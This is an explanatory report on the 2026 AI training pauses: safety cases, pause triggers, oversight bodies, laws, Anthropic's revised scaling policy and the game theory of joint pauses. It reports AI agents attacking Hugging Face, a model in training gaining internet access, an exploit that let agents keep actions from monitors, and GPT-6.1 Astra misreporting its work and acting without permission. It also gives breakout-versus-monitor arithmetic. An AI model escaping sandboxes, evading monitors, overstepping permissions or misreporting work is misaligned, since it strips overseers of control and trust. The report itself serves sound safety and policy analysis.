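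In the part on operations, the people running the training would hold a "pre-mortem" before a run, in which staff imagine that it has gone badly and record their dissent. They would list the remaining risks, get approval from senior leaders, and make sure they could pause the run or return to an earlier version. They would also need to trace every later use of a model that turned out to be misaligned. If it had written training data or graded other models, its faults could have spread, and stopping the original run would not remove them.

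The last part covers investigations of misalignment incidents, in which developers would look for the root cause, assess how well they had detected the problem, and disclose what they found. thezvi would count it as an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That would make a safety case more sensitive to near misses, which may be the only warning before a safeguard fails.

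Listing good safeguards is easier than showing that they work together. For illustration, suppose a model tries to break out in 10 percent of long runs, the sandbox fails in 5 percent of those attempts, and monitors miss 10 percent of the breakouts. If the failures are independent, an undetected breakout happens in one in 2,000 long runs. But a model that can defeat the sandbox may also be unusually good at hiding from monitors. If the monitors miss half of the breakouts, the figure rises to one in 400.

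There is some evidence that layers can fail in this way. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. They published the finding in October 2026, and OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards.

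OpenAI calls the full safety case "an aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models gain complex new behaviour at each level of capability. thezvi thinks fully implementing the guidelines would be a large improvement but still wouldn't produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so if reviewers accept a case for restarting a training run, the developer still needs separate grounds for letting employees or customers use the model.

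Anthropic has used a related method for models near a threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy required an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed a certain threshold for automated AI research, setting out the main risks from misaligned goals and how the company had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A developer that writes the argument before it is sure of needing one has a draft to build on if deployment is later blocked.

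### How the 2026 pauses ended

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned frontier run on hold for longer, until 28 August according to *Path to Astra*. In November, OpenAI described its pauses in general terms, as taking more time when needed to meet its safety standards.

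The September pause had a clearer ending. After a model in training gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, tightened network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down. Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

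OpenAI said that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This evidence is useful, but outsiders had no chance to question it before training restarted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the vulnerabilities they had found in their review.

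OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said this decision was separate from its pause in training other models. It set no condition for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra later, but it hopes to train future models from the same base.

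Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, because it wanted better security and alignment for that generation than it had at the time. No incident prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will delay further if it judges the improvements insufficient in January.

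During the pause, Anthropic is moving technical staff from capability work to safety and security. Dozens have already transferred, and more than 100 will follow. The company is also reviewing its training data and requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, so the delay doesn't stop all progress towards the next model.

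| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for resuming | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Partly the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning for release | More time to meet safety standards | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run, August | Partly the Hugging Face attack | That run | More time to meet safety standards | Hold ended on 28 August |
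| OpenAI, September | A model's access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results on alignment tests | Public release | None set | Release cancelled |
| Anthropic, November | Security and alignment below the standard it wanted | Pretraining of its next model | Sufficient improvement by January | Still in force |

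Most of these pauses were prompted more by how models behaved and how well the company could contain them than by a capability threshold. A policy based only on capability would not have required OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back because the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Developers probably need a separate trigger for bad behaviour, with its own tests and condition for restarting.

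When they paused, none of the companies published a measurable condition for resuming. Conditions such as "sufficient improvement" and "confidence" leave a company free to respond to what it learns, but they also let it restart whenever it likes. Before its security and alignment results come in, Anthropic could publish the results it requires, which would make its January decision easier to judge.

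### The people who can say no

OpenAI's safety proposal would give the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist each a veto over every training run. A paused run could restart only if all of them agreed. The leaders responsible for the run would also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and both would count in their performance reviews. This would give research managers a personal reason to care about safety, although they would presumably still want to finish the run.

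All the reviewers in that arrangement are executives of the company that wants to train the model. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't limited to one level of management. Technical staff may also know about problems that are missing from the written case.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, sits above the Safety Advisory Group and oversees safety decisions. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

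Anthropic has a different outside check in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to choose some of its directors. Since version 3.2 of the RSP, in April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. These powers help the trustees find out about a danger and make it harder for managers to pick friendly reviewers. But they do not include a veto on training or release, so if the Trust disagreed with management, it would have to act through the directors it chooses.

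Version 3.1, earlier that month, clarified that Anthropic can pause development whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it. The delay to pretraining is a pause of this kind. Anthropic can begin one without proving that a model has crossed a threshold, and can also end it without showing that it has met any threshold for restarting.

Google DeepMind spreads the decision across committees. Under its policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the response plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold goes to governance bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The wording doesn't specify which of the three must agree, so an outsider can't tell whether one council could keep a model on hold if another objected.

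Employees are a further check if they can raise concerns safely. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting RSP violations, which added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This check may matter most near the end of a pause, when the managers who want to restart supervise the people who know that a safeguard is unfinished.

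### What embedded evaluators can and cannot do

Embedded evaluators work inside a company but belong to an outside organisation. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will send researchers who study what happens inside a model, partly to monitor training runs.

Depending on the assessment, the four can see unreleased checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo is placing a team of six at OpenAI for four months. A team with this access can check a safety case against the underlying evidence. For example, if OpenAI claims that training gave a model no incentive to deceive, Apollo can examine the data and the record of changes to the training. Reviewers of a finished report would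 have to take these on trust.

The limits mostly concern what evaluators can tell the public. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of the terms. Apollo will publish two reports, each with methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge.

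The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off during a run, but there is no record of it and OpenAI won't confirm it, readers may learn only that Apollo couldn't complete part of its assessment.

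thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations and hopes that the pilot will lead to the employee-level access that OpenAI promised. Even full access would leave a gap, because an employee who sees everything still can't stop a training run without authority to do so. The evaluators' influence depends on OpenAI listening to them, or on readers of their reports putting pressure on the company. With two reports over four months, that pressure may come well after a pause as short as September's has ended.

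### Which laws can stop a model?

The European Union has the clearest existing power over frontier models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power concerns models on the European market, so it is much weaker against dangers that arise while a company trains a model or uses it in-house.

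The Act's Code of Practice regulates a company's internal decisions more closely, but it still lets each signatory judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, using criteria set in its own framework. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must add safeguards or withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, and then reassess the risks before proceeding. A company with lenient criteria can easily meet them unless the Commission challenges them.

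OpenAI has written one Frontier Governance Framework to meet both the European rules and California's Senate Bill 53. It applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

Senate Bill 53 gives no official the power to block a model. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, to report on new models when they release them, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, so a promise to pause has some legal force if it is written into the framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

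Companies can also choose which promises to put in the part that the state can enforce. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its RSP alongside it. The state may therefore be unable to enforce a commitment that appears only in the RSP. He worries more generally that a company could satisfy requirements for risk reports without taking them seriously, and that it is hard to write a rule to prevent this.

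The RAISE Act, as New York legislators approved it in 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The final Act requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

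Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported this kind of legislation because lawmakers did not yet know which risks to target. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its agreements with outside assessors as a way to meet its commitments under it. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no legal penalty.

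| Rule | Can it stop a model? | What else it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, on the European market | Requires testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the signatory itself finds the risk unacceptable | Covers development and use as well as release |
| California's SB 53 | No | Requires disclosure and fines developers that break their own frameworks |
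| New York's RAISE Act | No | Requires disclosure and rapid incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, as Amodei describes it | Requires disclosure |
| White House accord | No | Asks for internal controls and outside auditors |

Even without a special AI law, a court might order a company to pause. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by third parties. If a judge agreed, the court would decide when the pause began and whether OpenAI had met the condition for ending it. thezvi doubts the case has merit, and others objected on free-speech grounds. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide rules.

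### A regulator with the power to block

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would let the government block dangerous models. Amodei compared this power to the Federal Aviation Administration's authority to ground unsafe aircraft. He wanted the government to be able to reverse a release as well as prevent one. An agency could test the models itself or authorise private organisations to do so. The power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

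In November he went further and set out five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess risks at each stage, from training to release, and would publish serious incidents.
- An agency or approved outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Companies would admit embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period would slow the use of new models to build their successors.
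- Models at given levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could block training or deployment if they didn't.

The last of these would turn the companies' capability-triggered gates into law. A pause under it would end when the developer met the standard, which is close to a list of named safeguards. A pause resulting from an audit would end only when the agency no longer found the risk unacceptable, and the developer would probably have to persuade it with something like a safety case. In both cases, the company could no longer decide on its own that it had done enough.

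Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. An agency's approval to end a pause would therefore not protect a developer from liability if it restarted despite a danger it should have noticed.

Some critics doubt Anthropic's support for such a law. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, who agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would enact none of them. According to the article, the industry drafted that bill in October. It would override certain state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has promised to make the five principles a priority, and Bullock suggests that an easy way to check is to write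 a strong bill based on the essay and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

Other critics think no agency could use the power well. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. If an agency judged models one at a time, companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. Their objection applies equally to a safety case that a company's own executives accept. It gives regulators good reason to refuse approval when the evidence is weak, but an agency that always did so might block every frontier model.

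Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would accept that result for the most powerful systems. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation was in place. The pause would last until Congress and the agencies finished their work, so no test result or safety case could end it early. Amodei says a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

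Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* connects this worry to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally gain control of their own regulation.

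Amodei would guard against arbitrary decisions by restricting the agency to specified risks, requiring it to follow a clear procedure, and adding protections against political favouritism. US administrative law already offers some of this, because a company can ask a court to overturn an agency decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. Le Pogam is right that the power would be dangerous without such limits, but aviation and drug regulators hold similar powers within limits like these.

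A fair procedure does less to prevent capture. An agency can give reasons, hold hearings and still depend on the companies for its staff, its tests and most of its information. It would be especially dependent on them for information about training, because a data centre training a new model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to be inside the company, and evaluators who report to the agency would be more useful for this than evaluators whom the company can ask to remove evidence.

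A court may also take months to review an appeal against an order to pause, while the 2026 training pauses that have ended lasted days or weeks. A law would have to specify whether the model stays on hold until the court rules. With the hold in place, a mistaken order could cost a company more than any pause it has chosen for itself, but lifting the hold could put a dangerous model in use before the judge has read the evidence.

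## Can a company keep a pause commitment when rivals carry on?

Companies can keep short pauses while their rivals carry on, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in autumn 2026. An open-ended promise to pause is much harder to keep, because a company that stops for a year may lose its lead to a less careful developer. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. Most proposed remedies require rivals to stop together, which raises problems with antitrust law, China, and checking that everyone has stopped.

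### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety work fell behind. It made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the policy's example of a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it will probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped.

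Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The main promise stayed in place, and in May 2025 Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

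Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One recommendation is security strong enough to stop hackers backed by a major state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place.

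| Version | Promise to pause | Exception for rivals' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safety procedures fall behind | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to February 2026 | Whenever required safeguards are missing | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 onwards, since February 2026 | Only in two situations that depend on rivals | No longer an exception, since the promise itself depends on rivals |

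Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### When Anthropic would now delay

The current terms are in an appendix to version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. They apply to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and in either case automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

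| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own overall protection is at least as good as theirs |
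| At least one competitor has such a model, or soon will, and can't make a strong safety argument | No promise to delay |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The third row follows from the other terms, and it may well be the most likely case. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. If five rivals each had an independent 90 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be only a 59 percent chance that all five could. The first promise applies only while Anthropic has a lead. Anthropic doesn't define "soon", so it is unclear whether a rival three months behind would count.

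The appendix also leaves out models that are dangerous in other ways. If a model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate AI research, Anthropic would have to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but wouldn't have promised to delay the model.

Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. When the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make that argument harder to use, though the company still decides whether to use it.

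### Karnofsky's defence of the change

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer set out the if-then formula, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its responsible scaling policy (RSP). In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says the original policies had three aims: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core aim. He thinks a policy can achieve all three aims without being ironclad, because companies work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they set publicly. His best example is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks that seek weapons advice, which he believes the company wouldn't have achieved without something like the RSP.

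Karnofsky's most persuasive argument concerns the next set of safeguards. People generally took the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed hackers once its models crossed the next thresholds, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of the models crossing them within two years. He sees no plausible way to build such protection in that time without a pause, potentially of several years, or a comparable sacrifice. That might be worth doing if the rest of the industry did the same, but he doesn't expect it to.

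Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would persuade governments to act, because a company may lose confidence that its models are safe long before it can show that they are dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, he wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. A company that paused in this "grey zone" might appear to be raising a false alarm. He thinks pausing alone as a warning could someday be the best option, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

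A strict rule can also undermine the tests it depends on. Williams and Freund point out that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so means accepting very costly safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic officially attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, in which each developer's safety depends on what the others do, but Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If Anthropic is right, rules that bound every developer would make the old promise workable again, and Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for them. But if the grey zone is the main obstacle, a regulator would face it too.

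### Did Anthropic break a promise?

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements harder, both with Anthropic and between other companies and governments. He still thinks it better to announce the change than to violate the policy quietly later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. He considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold it accountable for the broken promise.

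The critics' clearest evidence is an exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger quoted the sentence in bold and suggested that the critic hadn't read the document. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

The texts support each side on different points. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, as Karnofsky says. METR's 2023 account of the framework also suggested an escape clause, under which a developer could keep scaling if other developers' models posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. But that developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften that language.

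He goes too far in saying that Anthropic's policy always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The 2023 version made an exception only for something close to an imminent catastrophe, and the broader warning came a year later.

When Anthropic dropped the promise, it used its general right to revise the policy rather than the exception. It did so before the promise became burdensome. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore made a unilateral promise and withdrew it, though people can reasonably disagree about whether withdrawing a promise that was always open to revision counts as breaking it. Karnofsky himself accepts that the policy easily gave the impression of binding Anthropic to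 pause alone, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

thezvi said he would publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. In November 2026 it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, though nothing in its policy required this. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Dario Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Investors didn't punish it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose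 on the news.

This is good evidence that a company can choose to pause for some weeks. It is much weaker evidence that a company could pause for a year, or pause when it has already fallen behind.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements in a field if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

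The last condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain more protective than those of its least careful rival. But if that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the condition. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, when it has a commercial reason to conclude that it has.

Google DeepMind's clause is looser because it doesn't require a rival to release something dangerous first. In its February 2025 framework, the company wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

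Karnofsky recommended escape clauses in his 2024 primer. Without one, a careful company might lose the market to a careless one. But if every company has one, each can cite another's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own, and the least careful developer then influences everyone's standards.

### A game between two companies

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) compared the companies' position to a problem in game theory in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. The table gives invented payoffs for two AI companies, with the first company's listed first.

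| | Second company pauses | Second company carries on |
|---|---|---|
| First company pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First company carries on | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second company pauses, the first gets 3 by pausing and 4 by carrying on. If the second carries on, the first gets 0 by pausing and 1 by carrying on. Carrying on is better by 1 in both cases, and the second company faces the same choice. So both carry on and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

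With a penalty of *F* for carrying on, carrying on is worth 4 − *F* if the rival pauses and 1 − *F* if it doesn't. Pausing is the better choice in both cases if *F* is greater than 1. If the penalty is 1.5, for example, pausing is worth 3 rather than 2.5 when the rival pauses, and 0 rather than −0.5 when it doesn't. A payment of more than 1 to each company that pauses would have the same effect.

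A public promise to pause can act as a self-imposed penalty, because a company that breaks it loses trust. But if only one company makes the promise, it pauses and gets a payoff of 0 while its rival carries on and gets 4. Anthropic feared roughly this outcome under its old policy. A conditional promise avoids the problem. If each company will pause only when the other does, and each can see what the other is doing, they are choosing between both pausing, for 3 each, and both carrying on, for 1 each.

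### What the table leaves out

The table covers only the two companies, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose a careful company's work exposes the public to 2 units of expected harm and a careless company's work exposes it to 8. If the careful company stops, the total expected harm to the public falls from 10 to 8, even though that company loses by stopping.

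Anthropic disputes this last step. It argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. In the example, a lone pause would leave the public worse off only if it made the careless company's work more harmful by over 2 units. The case against pausing alone therefore depends on the size of this effect. The version 3.0 policy explains why the effect might occur but doesn't estimate how large it would be.

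A company's leaders might also lose control of their own model, which makes carrying on less attractive to them. If carrying on alone were worth 2 instead of 4, each company would want to pause as long as the other did. They would need reliable information about each other, but no penalty for carrying on. OpenAI describes a similar situation when it complains of making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

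A company may also gain from being visibly careful. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". This effect could raise the payoff for pausing alone above 0, although a reputation for caution is probably worth less to a company whose products have fallen behind.

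The companies will also face the same decision many times, so each can punish the other for cheating. Let *w* be the weight a company gives to the next round relative to the current one, and suppose that once either company cheats, neither ever pauses again. If both pause every time, each gets 3/(1 − *w*). A company that cheats gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Pausing is at least as good if *w* is one-third or more, which isn't very demanding.

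This way out fails if one round can decide the race. A company that carries on while its rival pauses might use its new model to build the next one, and be too far ahead to punish by the time its rival responds. The more AI speeds up AI research, the more the companies' choice resembles the single round in the table.

### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme for a joint pause in a 2023 paper. As Felstead (2026) describes it in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and find ways to make it safe, and work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

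This removes much of the penalty for honesty, because a company that finds a danger no longer stops alone. But one failed test would halt several companies, so each would have reason to dispute the others' results. The developers would also have to agree on which models are "similar", and a company that stayed out of the scheme could use the pause to catch up. The scheme works best when test results are clear, and Karnofsky's grey zone suggests they often won't be.

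Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead quotes its conditions from an essay on AI systems that build their own successors. Several well-resourced companies, in several countries, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. Anthropic's statement is the kind of conditional promise that works in the two-company game, but nobody has yet built the verification system needed to test it.

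Employees have also called for a joint slowdown. According to Axios, OpenAI staff were among those who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in the summer of 2026. One of them, Leo Gao, compared an explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that developers had to coordinate to survive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the Hugging Face attack that pacing AI development might be necessary to give society time to adapt.

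Petitions don't bind anyone. A 2023 petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called for a six-month halt to large training runs. Tens of thousands of people signed, but Felstead notes that no company stopped, since none could be confident that the others would follow. The later petition may have more influence inside the companies, because they can't easily replace the researchers who signed it.

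### Common standards

In its November 2026 call for shared standards, OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. It also proposed requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, with thresholds defined partly by perplexity. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Standards are easier to agree on than a halt because they let any company that meets them continue its work. They can also start with a small step by one company, as when OpenAI published its perplexity scores before anyone else had agreed to do so. This gave its rivals useful information and required nothing from them. But the proposal has no penalty for a company that crosses a threshold without the safeguards, so carrying on is still the better choice in the two-company game. OpenAI concedes that interpreting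 the standards will require some judgement but doesn't say who will decide.

Anthropic's policy suggests that, until governments act, independent standards bodies and auditors could review companies' safety arguments and hold them to a high standard through voluntary arrangements. An independent body would be a more credible judge than the companies, but member companies could still leave if it ruled against them, unless customers, insurers or investors insisted on its approval.

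Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In its October roadmap, the company says that rules against deploying dangerous models may need an added element that addresses the pace of development.

### Antitrust law

In the United States, competitors who agree to pause may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. A joint pause takes the form of such an agreement, because the companies agree to stop developing and releasing products.

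Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, finds that the danger depends on how companies design the pause.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals don't have to follow |
| Each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, which triggers the pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test still halts another's work |
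| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High | Lawyers may advise against signing |
| A law requires companies to stop at set thresholds | Very low, because companies are obeying the law | Congress has to pass it |

The features that make a pause work also increase the legal risk. A binding commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties for cheating all help to prove that the companies made an agreement. If the companies themselves wrote the penalty that solves the two-company game into a contract, it would be strong evidence in an antitrust case.

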